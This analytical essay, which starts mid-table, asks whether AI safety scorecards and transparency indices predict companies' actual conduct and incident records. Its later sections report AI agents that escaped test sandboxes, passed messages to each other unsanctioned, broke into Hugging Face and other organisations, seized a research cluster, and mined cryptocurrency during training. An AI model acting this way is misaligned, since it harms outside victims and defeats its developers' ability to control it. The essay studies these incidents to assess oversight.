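| Unsafe | No companies in this example. A false claim would score high. | 40 companies. They score low, correctly. |

A grader who assumes that a company has no programme unless it discloses one is right about 52 of the 100 companies, fewer than the 60 they would get right by assuming, without reading anything, that every company had one.

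The "unsafe and open" group is empty in the example but probably not in practice. It would include companies that describe ineffective safeguards, or that do something useful in one place and undermine it elsewhere. Wang and colleagues decided to give credit for constructive steps even when a company's other behaviour contradicted them. Meta, for example, got its point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

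A company that admits a gap also belongs in this group. Under a rubric like this one, the admission would score zero, the same as silence, and critics could quote it, so the company would do better to say nothing.

### An index that claims to measure only transparency

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), from Stanford, avoids part of this problem by claiming to measure only developers' "comprehensive transparency". Its stated aim is to get them to share more information. Each of the 100 indicators covers whether a developer has disclosed a particular fact, such as the wages it pays the people who produce its training data. A developer earns that point by publishing the wages, even if they are low.

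In the 2025 edition, a developer could earn a point for energy use by stating that it did not have the figure and naming the supplier that did. This rule is reasonable in a transparency index because readers learn whom to ask, but it would not make sense in a rating of environmental performance.

| Edition | Companies | Source of evidence | Indicators | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
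| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers' search of public documents | Original 100 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports from the companies | Same 100 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven company reports, six compiled by researchers | 55 new, 36 adapted, 9 unchanged | 41 | 95 |

The jump in scores between 2023 and 2024 gives a rough idea of how much companies leave unpublished. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) kept the indicators but replaced the researchers' own search for evidence with reports submitted by developers. Developers released information on an average of 16.6 indicators that had not been public before, which accounted for 14.2 of the 58 points in the average score. A search of public documents would therefore have missed about a quarter of the points. The true share of unpublished information could be higher, because developers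 still withheld a lot and five of the nineteen contacted sent no report.

AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, scored 25 points in 2023 for a model called Jurassic-2. Seven months later the same model scored 75, after the company had submitted a report and, during the process, published its first model card. That is a success for a transparency index. On a safety scorecard, the same jump would have implied that the company had become three times as safe, although most of what changed was the documentation.

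The drop in 2025 is hard to interpret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) made many indicators stricter. In earlier editions, a developer could earn a point by describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation", but now it must list the capabilities it specifically trained for. The set of companies also changed, and only seven wrote their own reports. Averaging the published scores gives about 54 for those seven and about 25 for the other six.

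Wan and colleagues think this gap exists mainly because companies that write their own reports can supply information the researchers could not have found, but they also suspect that the companies that declined are less open. They checked six indicators that depend on inherently public information, such as downloadable weights or a log of model changes. The companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points on these, and the others averaged 3.5. That gap is proportionally much smaller than the overall one, which suggests that a good part of the overall difference comes from writing the report.

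Some companies did become less open. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed that its training data contained 1.2 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models process), but it did not disclose the size in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplies its computing power, and Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. Seven of the nine companies in both editions scored lower in 2025.

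The 2025 edition also returned to weight security and found that eight of thirteen companies disclosed how they prevent theft of their weights. Wan and colleagues contrast this with the end of 2024, when eleven of sixteen had published nothing, and credit the improvement to disclosures that the index itself prompted. But only six companies appear in both studies. The published scores show that four of them had already disclosed something, Meta still disclosed nothing, and only IBM went from no points on weight security to a point. Most of the apparent improvement therefore comes from scoring different companies. IBM may have strengthened its security in the meantime, but it could have earned the point just by describing the security it already had.

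If safety scores measure something other than openness, they should sometimes rank companies differently from the transparency index. Of the five companies that both SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute rated, Anthropic scored highest on transparency in 2025 with 46 points, followed by Google with 41, OpenAI with 35, Meta with 31 and xAI with 14. The institute's Summer 2026 safety ranking is the same except that OpenAI is ahead of Google. The transparency index doesn't claim to measure safety, yet its rank correlation with the institute's ranking is 0.9, the same as that of SaferAI's ratings of safety policies.

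As in the earlier comparison, the result is only suggestive because it covers just five companies. Some of the match is also built in, because the institute counts disclosure directly in its Information Sharing domain. Careful companies may also be both open and safe, in which case the rankings should agree. A better test would need companies that are open but poorly protected, or well protected but secretive, and outsiders cannot reliably identify them.

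### Whether openness makes companies safer

Disclosure may still deserve a place in a safety score because it may improve safety as well as indicate it. A company that publishes its tests, including the code and the questions it put to the model, lets other researchers rerun them and find mistakes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by an expert group at the request of the state's governor, similarly argues that public disclosure makes accountability much more likely because governments, journalists, campaigners and academics can all use the information. It also cites experience in computer security, which suggests that hiding flaws does not work and that reporting them in a coordinated way makes systems safer.

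Wan and colleagues point out that reporting a model's risks could increase a developer's liability and the chance of lawsuits. A developer that has documented a harm its model can cause will find it hard to plead ignorance later, so it has a reason to fix the problem before release.

Published text also lets outsiders notice when a company weakens its commitments. SaferAI caught Google DeepMind's softer wording on safety cases only because both versions were public. Similarly, Wan and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's documentation for o3 included much less about how the company enforces its usage rules than its documentation for GPT-4 had. A company that publishes nothing can drop a safeguard without outsiders finding out.

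Finally, penalising silence may make silence more informative. If a low grade embarrasses companies, those with real safeguards will start to describe them. In the example above, raising the share of companies with the safeguard that disclose it from a fifth to nine-tenths cuts the chance that a silent company has it from 55% to 13%. A rubric that is unfair to quiet companies in its first year could become fairly accurate by its fifth, provided that companies without safeguards don't start claiming to have them.

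Companies sometimes reply that describing their security would help attackers. Wang and colleagues accept that full disclosure could help attackers, but each of their weight-security indicators was met by at least one company, which suggests that the others could disclose more. Wan and colleagues add that Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information, disclosed enough to earn the point on theft prevention. The security objection seems weak when a company is asked only for a general description, though it is much stronger when the description must be detailed.

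Liability is a more serious problem for the argument because it also gives companies a reason to keep quiet about risks or not look for them. Twelve of the thirteen companies in the 2025 index published evaluations of what their models can do, which help sell the models. Only four tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. A company that tests thoroughly and reports what it finds may face more lawsuits than one that never tests. Reporting bias distorts incident records in a similar way.

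Outsiders also cannot check much of what companies do disclose, so readers mostly have to trust it. IBM was the only one of the thirteen companies to publish a risk evaluation that others could reproduce, and none published a reproducible evaluation of its safeguards. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites scholars who warn of "transparency washing", where companies and regulators pursue transparency instead of more substantive change, and it states that transparency alone will not repair or prevent harm.

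To show that disclosure makes companies safer, researchers would need a measure of safety that does not come from the companies' disclosures. They could use the results of confidential security inspections, or the rate at which outside testers get past a model's safeguards. They could then compare companies' safety before and after a law required disclosure, using companies the law did not cover as a control group.

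Simply comparing open companies with secretive ones would mislead. IBM has the highest transparency score in the index's history, and it reports spending about $10 million to build one of its main models, a small sum for the field. Wan and colleagues found that developers are most secretive about computing power for the models thought to have used the most of it. Open companies could therefore look safer merely because their models are less powerful.

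The evidence is mostly about disclosure leading to more disclosure, as with AI21 Labs. Wang and colleagues found little evidence yet on the merits of voluntary and mandatory AI policies, because so many are new. Bommasani and colleagues cite Kogen's study of an index that ranked 26 large technology and telecoms companies on their privacy and free-expression policies. Kogen studied internal documents, interviewed people at 11 of the companies and at 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the index had clear influence.

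Bommasani and colleagues also cite a more relevant study, which measured how the systems themselves performed. Researchers tested face recognition systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii and published results showing that they worked much worse for some demographic groups than for others. When Raji and Buolamwini retested them about a year later, all three had narrowed the gaps considerably. Systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first test had not covered, had gaps about as large as the original three had at first. This comparison makes it plausible that publicity caused the improvement. But outsiders ran the tests and published the results, so the study supports independent testing more than it supports giving companies credit for what they choose to reveal.

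## Written commitments compared with what companies did

Outsiders can rarely test a company's safeguards, but they can sometimes check whether it kept its promises, because part of what it does becomes public when it releases a model or rewrites its policy. The two main scorecards make limited use of this evidence. SaferAI excludes conduct by design, and the Future of Life Institute includes some of it but doesn't check companies' promises one by one. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the institute's Winter 2025 index. Its title is about promises, but its text compares companies with "emerging global standards", which a company could fail to meet even if it kept every promise it had made.

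### Model cards that came late

Google was among the companies that promised the White House in 2023 to report publicly on what their models could and could not do. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, without a model card. Google said that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model internally, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. It published one on 16 April.

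xAI took longer with Grok 4. It released the model on 9 July 2025 and published a card on 20 August, six weeks later. In the meantime Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but nobody outside could see the results.

Both companies claimed to have done the tests but published their reports late, so the delays are better evidence about openness than about risk. They also matter somewhat for risk, because the public was using the models before other researchers could check the testing for mistakes. SaferAI's score for xAI doesn't reflect the delay, because SaferAI awards points for a promise to share results when the company writes it down.

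California has since made a similar promise compulsory. According to the law firm O'Melveny, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report each time they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model, and the largest developers must include a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessment. Google's defence would now raise the legal question of whether an experimental release counts as deployment.

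### OpenAI and its own frameworks

SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The first public dispute over that duty came within weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. At that level, OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

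OpenAI replied that it had complied. It said the extra safeguards apply only when a model has both high cyber risk and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and pointed to a clarification in the safety report published with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies and internal experts' judgement.

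The Midas Project responded that OpenAI could hardly be sure the new model fell short, since the company's previous, weaker model had already topped public benchmarks for autonomous work. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. The second point seems stronger, because a company that waits to interpret an ambiguous promise until it has to act on it will be tempted to choose the less demanding reading. A grader who had scored the framework a month earlier could reasonably have given credit for the stricter reading.

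More allegations followed in September. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, OpenAI should give each new model a risk level from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project found no such levels in the documentation for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian account of reporting by Fortune. OpenAI again denied any violation. It had assessed both models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it described as the basis of its approach, and it said the newer document explains how its practices meet regulatory requirements. The Midas Project objects that the older framework has no separate assessment of loss of control.

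The allegation is hard to judge from outside. OpenAI may have assigned the levels without publishing them, in which case the question is whether it promised in the framework to publish them. Graders also have to decide which document counts when a company has two. Anthropic has two as well, and they use "catastrophic risk" in different senses. In its compliance framework, written for regulators, the threshold for large-scale harm includes 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, "catastrophic risk" refers to far more extreme outcomes, such as existential threats.

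No regulator or court appears to have published a finding on any of these allegations. In February the California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. It sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, but over the July incident in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* lists one claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance, but none under SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the incident fell outside SB 53's rules on disclosure and enforcement.

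The suit still concerns the gap between what OpenAI said and what it did, because California alleges that the company made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing. OpenAI responded that the state had singled it out over a problem every major lab has identified, and that it had since strengthened its safeguards and published independent reports, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

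### Whistleblowing policies and whistleblowers

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index allows a limited comparison of companies' whistleblowing policies with their conduct. The institute scored the quality of each company's policy from 0 to 10 and separately collected evidence on how the company had treated people who raised concerns. The policy score covers 29 items in five groups: reporting channels, protection from retaliation, investigations, oversight of the system, and provisions specific to AI. The institute did not score the track record, so readers have to compare the two themselves.

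| Company | Policy score | Track record in the institute's evidence | Governance grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | No reported retaliation; gave up non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in 2024 | B |
| Google DeepMind | 5.6 | An engineer claims Google dismissed him for protesting against military work, which Google denies | C- |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | Fired an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature, citing a different reason | C |
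| Meta | 4.7 | Obtained a ruling that stops a former director from promoting her memoir, with $50,000 for each breach | D+ |
| xAI | 1.0 | Staff leaked an internal project; no reported retaliation | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.5 | Alibaba dismissed an employee in 2021 after she publicly accused her manager of sexual assault | D- |
| Mistral | 0.5 | Nothing reported | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | Nothing reported | F |
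| Z.ai | 0.0 | Nothing reported | F |

The reviewers found that the track records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba were "not consistent with" their policies. Three of these companies are among the four with the best policies. Only Anthropic has both a relatively good policy and no reported retaliation.

Alibaba doesn't really belong with the other three. The reviewers presumably had in mind its code of ethics, which promises no retaliation, but its policy scored only 0.5. A reader who relied on that score would have expected a poor record.

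Companies with better policies probably don't treat whistleblowers worse, even though the table shows them with worse track records. Google and Meta employ far more people than DeepSeek or Mistral, and American and British journalists follow them closely, so more of their disputes become public. Some of the evidence also has little to do with AI safety. One of the Google cases concerned a sales employee who had reported a manager's sexual remarks to clients, and a judge dismissed all three of her claims. A scandal may also lead a company to improve its policy, so that an old scandal and a new policy appear together. It is safer to conclude that the policy scores give little help in guessing the track records.

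The policy scores are also lowest on the items closest to what companies do in practice. No company got any points for checking whether whistleblowers suffer retaliation after an investigation ends, or for measuring how well its whistleblowing system works. Only Meta scored any points on oversight of the system, for its staff training. Google got its 5.6 without publishing a whistleblowing policy, partly because of its answers to the institute's survey.

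The reviewers' final grades take conduct into account. Google DeepMind scored almost the same as Anthropic on policy but got a C- for governance, while Anthropic got a B. Some of that gap may come from legal structure, since Anthropic has a trust that can appoint directors and Google DeepMind is part of an ordinary for-profit company. Conduct counted for less among the lowest-ranked companies. Alibaba Cloud, which had a documented dismissal, ranked above Z.ai, which had no reported incidents and no published policy.

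### The pledges to pause

Large promises are harder to test because the situation they cover may never arise, or the company may change them first. The largest promise in the frontier safety frameworks was to stop development if safeguards fell behind. Anthropic made it in September 2023 and dropped it in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, its capability thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models appear before such trials finish. Second, governments had been slow to act and had come to favour competitiveness over safety. Third, the strictest safeguards might be impossible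 for one company alone. RAND describes its highest security level, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

These reasons reflect a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if it stopped while its rivals carried on, less responsible developers could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also saw a perverse incentive in the old policy not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive measures or a pause.

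Anthropic's new policy keeps some unconditional promises, including its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. Stronger measures, such as security good enough to stop states from stealing model weights, are now recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic added a roadmap of public but non-binding safety goals and promised a Risk Report every three to six months assessing the overall danger from its models.

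Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by GovAI that represents only their own views, started out critical and became more favourable. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking the old pledge would have damaged its reputation more than publishing a frank report will. They also worry that other companies may treat the change as an excuse to promise less. But they value the Risk Reports, particularly because these will cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. They conclude that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that the company won't follow in practice.

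Williams and Freund also point out that the old pledge was weaker than it looked. A footnote in the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the second version extended this to cases where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause, but they say many people took the pledge as binding and Anthropic did not correct them.

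The Future of Life Institute's panel was harsher. One reviewer judged that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". The reviewers also found that OpenAI's updated framework allows the company to relax its requirements depending on what competitors do, that Google DeepMind has in effect voided its earlier pause commitments, and that Meta has backslid on its own commitments. Anthropic can't have caused all of this, because OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's change. Google DeepMind and Meta published new versions in April 2026 and may have been following Anthropic, but the timing alone doesn't show that they were. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns.

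How a grader should treat the change depends on how likely the company was to keep the old pledge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pause would remove half of the risk in the situation it covers, and that the company has a 5% chance of pausing. The pledge would then cut expected risk by 2.5%. A modest promise that removes 4% of the risk, and that the company has a 90% chance of keeping, would cut it by 3.6%. A rubric that rewards firm wording would score the pledge higher. But the pledge may itself make a pause more likely, an effect Williams and Freund fear losing. If it raises the chance from 5% to 15%, the expected cut is 7.5%, and dropping the pledge was a loss. A grader can't determine from either version of the policy whether 5% or 15% is right.

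### The pauses of 2026

The companies paused work more than their weakened policies would have led a reader to expect. Within months of Anthropic's change, both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work after their AI agents reached outside systems without permission. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused, for two weeks, part of the training that prepares its latest models for release. By its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026), it held back its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September, after another incident, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool-using operation of its most capable models.

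The 2026 pauses differed from those in the old pledges, which were meant to stop a company before it reached a dangerous level of capability without adequate safeguards. Companies paused in 2026 after safeguards had failed, and they chose the scope themselves. The August pauses lasted only weeks.

OpenAI's August pause is harder to classify. Its framework still provides for a halt in development at the "Critical" level, and on 7 August the company said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached that level for cybersecurity. The framework, the July break-in, or both may have prompted the pause, and only OpenAI is in a position to know which. If the framework caused it, the pause is one of the best examples so far of a costly written commitment affecting what a company did.

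The pauses didn't affect the institute's grades in the Summer 2026 edition, because its evidence predates them. It isn't obvious whether they should raise or lower a grade in a later edition. A reviewer could reasonably conclude that a company will give up progress for safety, or that its safeguards weren't good enough to begin with.

### What compliance reviews can check

An outside reviewer with access to a company could settle some of these questions. Anthropic's policy commits it to a yearly third-party review of whether it has kept its main procedural commitments. These include appointing an officer to oversee the policy and giving staff an anonymous way to report violations, both of which a reviewer can confirm from records and interviews. A clean result would show that the company follows its rules, but not whether its tests bring out everything a model can do or whether its safeguards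 would stop a determined attacker.

Anthropic's Risk Reports deal with those harder questions, but they rarely need outside review. Version 3.0 of its policy requires independent review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model, a very high bar, and Anthropic has significantly redacted the report. When the policy came out, Anthropic said that none of its models required such a review yet, though it was running pilots. Anthropic argues that broader outside review isn't feasible yet because no well-established organisations exist to do it. Williams and Freund reply that, even if this is true, Anthropic could do more to help create them, and that until then it will be "grading its own homework".

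Other companies offer less evidence that they keep their commitments. According to the institute's reviewers, Google DeepMind has no formal audit, and almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay their outside testers, which the institute says limits the testers' independence. Paid testers may still do honest work, but they examine models and don't check whether a company has kept its promises.

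Watchdogs such as the Midas Project check companies' promises, but only against published documents. Prosecutors can also demand unpublished ones. According to IBTimes UK's account of California's complaint, OpenAI reported to state officials more than 80 cases of agents escaping its control in tests, which readers would not have learned from a safety framework or a letter grade.

### How often text predicts conduct

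Nobody has measured how often AI companies keep their safety promises, and we can't estimate a rate from the cases here. Watchdogs and journalists look for broken promises, so kept ones seldom make the news. For example, Anthropic promised stricter safeguards for more capable models and says it activated them in May 2025, which attracts less attention than a missing model card. But outsiders can't see whether companies keep promises about internal matters such as the security of model weights, so some broken promises will go unnoticed.

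The Seoul commitments are the closest thing to a fair sample, because every signatory made the same promise and anyone can check whether it was kept. By Stelling and colleagues' count, two-thirds published the framework they had promised. Publishing a document is about the easiest safety commitment to keep, however. Companies probably keep harder promises less often, though no comparable count exists.

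A count of broken promises would miss those that companies withdraw before they have to keep them. Anthropic restructured its policy, in its words, "before we reach these higher levels", so it never had to choose between pausing and breaking its pledge. It also removed a threshold for models that could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. Crossing that threshold would have obliged it to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. SB 53 doesn't prevent such changes. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, says the law calls for companies to adopt a plan of their choice and be honest about it, "changing it as needed". A company could therefore weaken its plan every year and still comply.

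Missing or weak written policies are also a poor guide to what companies do. The 2026 pauses went beyond what Anthropic's new policy required. OpenAI itself disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, although California's rules apparently didn't require it to. DeepSeek and Z.ai have no public whistleblowing policy and no reported retaliation, but retaliation may have gone unreported.

Written commitments seem to predict conduct best when they are easy to keep, have a deadline and produce something the public can see, though Google and xAI were weeks late even with commitments like these. They predict it worst when they are hard to keep and the company decides for itself whether they apply yet, as with OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic's pledge to pause. Most of what a framework could do to prevent a catastrophe depends on commitments that are hard to keep.

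## Grades compared with the incident record

Incidents can test a grade more directly than promises can, because they show where safeguards failed. If high grades indicate low catastrophic risk, highly graded companies should have fewer serious incidents than similar companies with low ones. The opposite seemed to happen in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI, which have the two highest grades in the Future of Life Institute's index, disclosed within ten days of each other that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

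### The break-ins of 2026

OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. It had reduced their usual safeguards for the test and put them in an environment without direct internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got online anyway, passed messages to one another without permission, and entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 and 12 July. They were mostly looking for answers to the test. They took a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face and later gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. In an update to its first public account, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used exposed login details to get into four accounts on other services.

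Anthropic's agents didn't have to escape to reach the internet, because Irregular, an outside firm that helps Anthropic test its models, had given them access. Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). It had told the models to break into software built for the test, but they broke into real companies instead. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which this had happened, or about one in 23,500, according to its figures quoted on a software developer's blog (Willison, 2026). Four of the six hit the same organisation.

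On 15 October India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, announced that AI companies had reported their agents reading confidential business records of Indian organisations during tests. It named no companies, but a senior official told The Indian Express that the models came from Anthropic and OpenAI (*IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*). These cases may overlap with ones the companies had already made public. The Straits Times also reports that OpenAI has apologised for an agent's hacking of an Australian government website, and that Anthropic has disclosed at least four break-ins in 2026 (*Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, government says*, 2026).

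| Company | Overall grade, July 2026 | Incident | When it happened | When the public learned | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Agents entered the systems of three organisations | From April 2026 | 30 July 2026 | Anthropic |
| OpenAI | C | Agents entered Hugging Face's systems | 11–12 July 2026, after earlier escapes from May | 16 July (the break-in) and 21 July (OpenAI's part in it) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
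| OpenAI | C | An agent hacked an Australian government website | Unclear | By October 2026 | Unclear; OpenAI has apologised |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, according to an Indian official | C+ and C | Agents read Indian organisations' business records | Unclear | 15 October 2026 | CERT-In, after the developers told it |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | An agent in training connected to an outside address and mined cryptocurrency | 2025 or earlier | 2025 | Alibaba's researchers, in a paper |

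The best-documented break-ins therefore involved the two companies with the highest grades. The evidence on Google DeepMind and Meta, which came third and fourth, is thinner. The Future of Life Institute lists no agent break-ins for either company, but its evidence stops on 3 June. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the agents that developers use internally, in which both companies took part along with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR documented dozens of cases across all the major AI companies in which agents acted against the intentions of their developers or users. Most were far milder than breaking into another company.

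Among the five lowest-graded companies, the institute lists a comparable case only for Alibaba Cloud. During routine training, its agent ROME explored internal networks and diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency without being asked. A firewall detected this before the research team did. The institute doesn't report that ROME entered anyone else's systems, and its reviewers credited Alibaba with handling the case properly. The institute lists no agents acting outside their instructions at xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, but none of these companies took part in METR's assessment, so outsiders had less chance of finding such a case.

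### What the graders could have known

The institute's reviewers could not have marked OpenAI down for the Hugging Face break-in, because the index came out first. Axios reported its release on 7 July. The Anthropic break-ins had begun in April, well before the institute stopped collecting evidence, but Anthropic didn't know about them. It searched its records only after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. Even an auditor with full access to the company in May would have missed them without reading the test logs.

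OpenAI's case is different because some of its staff had seen warning signs before the cut-off. Its agents left their first unauthorised message on 12 May and reached the internet on 26 May. OpenAI says an internal team noticed both in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage, but the leaders who handled it didn't know about the message board. OpenAI closed some of the gaps and restarted the tests, and within days the agents had found new ways out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the company's technical report that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. An inspector who had interviewed the right team in early June might have learned enough to lower the grade.

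The institute's written comments came closer to identifying the problem than its grades did. Its reviewers advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before a model is widely used inside the company, and a model that OpenAI used only internally later drove the break-in. But the Risk Assessment domain covers each company's flagship model, which for OpenAI was GPT-5.5. The institute ranked OpenAI first in that domain for its wide range of tests and its work with outside testers. OpenAI's letter grade there was a C+, the same as Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's, although OpenAI's agents had first reached the internet without permission in May.

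### Why the pattern doesn't show that high grades mean danger

The institute's grading criteria explain part of the link between grades and break-ins. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents got into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations, and the institute gives credit for evaluations of dangerous capabilities in its Risk Assessment domain. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai all got an F in that domain. A company that never tests whether its models can hack won't have an agent break out of a hacking test, but it may release a model without knowing what it can do, which could be worse.

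Capability also matters. OpenAI's agents found and used previously unknown software flaws, and an agent without that skill would have stayed where it was. The institute's grades don't adjust for such differences.

The number of known incidents also depends on who looks for them. The leading companies are usually defended on the grounds that they search harder and so find more, but this fits Anthropic better than OpenAI. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company connected its agents to the break-in the next day. That led Anthropic to check its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) urges other developers to do the same. If Hugging Face had been less alert, the public might not have learned of either company's break-ins that month. According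 to CERT-In, none of the affected Indian organisations noticed anything, so the only Indian cases on record are those that developers found and chose to report.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* shows how much an incident count can depend on what companies disclose. METR has collected 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. It found 18 of them while testing models itself, and participating companies shared two anonymously. The other 24 came from public sources, 21 from Anthropic's system cards (its name for model cards) and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's high count mostly reflects its willingness to describe such cases in enough detail for METR to use, so the count is a poor way to rank developers' safety. METR warns that there may be much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch.

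A long disclosure can still be selective. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the break-in, and that the research groups METR and Redwood Research published 91 pages of their own. OpenAI had asked the two groups to look only at 7 to 13 July, so the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI for information about the warnings in May and June.

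A safer company can end up with a worse incident record. Suppose companies A and B each run a million agent tests in a year. A's agents escape a quarter as often as B's, but A reads its logs carefully and publishes everything it finds, so it could report more escapes than B.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Escapes | 10 | 40 |
| Escapes the company detects | 8 (80%) | 4 (10%) |
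| Escapes the company publishes | 8 (all it detects) | 2 (half of what it detects) |

If company A publishes eight incidents and company B publishes two, the public may conclude that A is four times as dangerous even when B is the more dangerous of the two. The number of published incidents is the number of runs multiplied by the escape rate, the share of escapes the company detects, and the share of detected escapes it publishes. Readers usually know only the number published. Anthropic's figure of six runs in 141,006 is unusually informative because it includes the number of runs, but nobody can compare developers' rates without similar figures from the others.

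If A ran ten million tests instead of one million, it would have 100 escapes to B's 40. Each test would still be safer at A, but more would go wrong there in total. Differences in detection and disclosure make the incident record misleading, but a difference in exposure is a real difference in risk. Exposure can therefore explain why well-run companies have more incidents, but the grades leave it out, so they don't measure catastrophic risk.

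The incidents aren't independent of one another either. Anthropic traced its three to a misunderstanding with a single contractor, so they are closer to one failure with three victims than to three separate failures. Anthropic's search also followed OpenAI's disclosure, so Anthropic appears in the record partly because OpenAI did.

Neither of the two main scorecards tests its grades statistically against incidents. SaferAI's researchers assume that better frameworks go with lower risk. The institute uses incidents as evidence for its grades, so a later correlation between grades and incidents would be partly circular. The July 2026 grades avoid that problem for the break-ins, because the reviewers didn't know about them.

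If break-ins had struck two of the institute's nine companies at random, the chance of hitting the two with the highest grades would be 1 in 36, or about 3%. If Alibaba Cloud's case also counts, the affected companies rank first, second and sixth. Of the 84 possible sets of three companies, seven rank at least that high on average, which raises the chance to about 8%. Neither figure deserves much weight, because the comparison was chosen only after the break-ins became known and the cases influenced one another. The 2026 break-ins don't support the idea that a higher grade means fewer break-ins, but they also don't show that higher grades lead to more.

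None of these events was a catastrophe. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers, and the Indian official described the damage there as relatively limited. The events still bear on catastrophic risk more closely than most incidents, because the agents got around their developer's controls and attacked outside systems without being told to. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot". In its earlier catalogue, METR found that the worst cases came close to what agents would need to set up a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning copies running without the company's permission. METR judged that keeping one running against a determined effort to shut it down was well beyond the agents' observed abilities.

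### Harm to users as a second record

The institute does grade companies on another set of incidents, mostly harms to people who use their products. In the Summer 2026 edition, it added an indicator called Major Safety Incidents & Response to the Current Harms domain. The indicator covers publicly reported incidents that caused or could have caused serious harm, and how the company responded.

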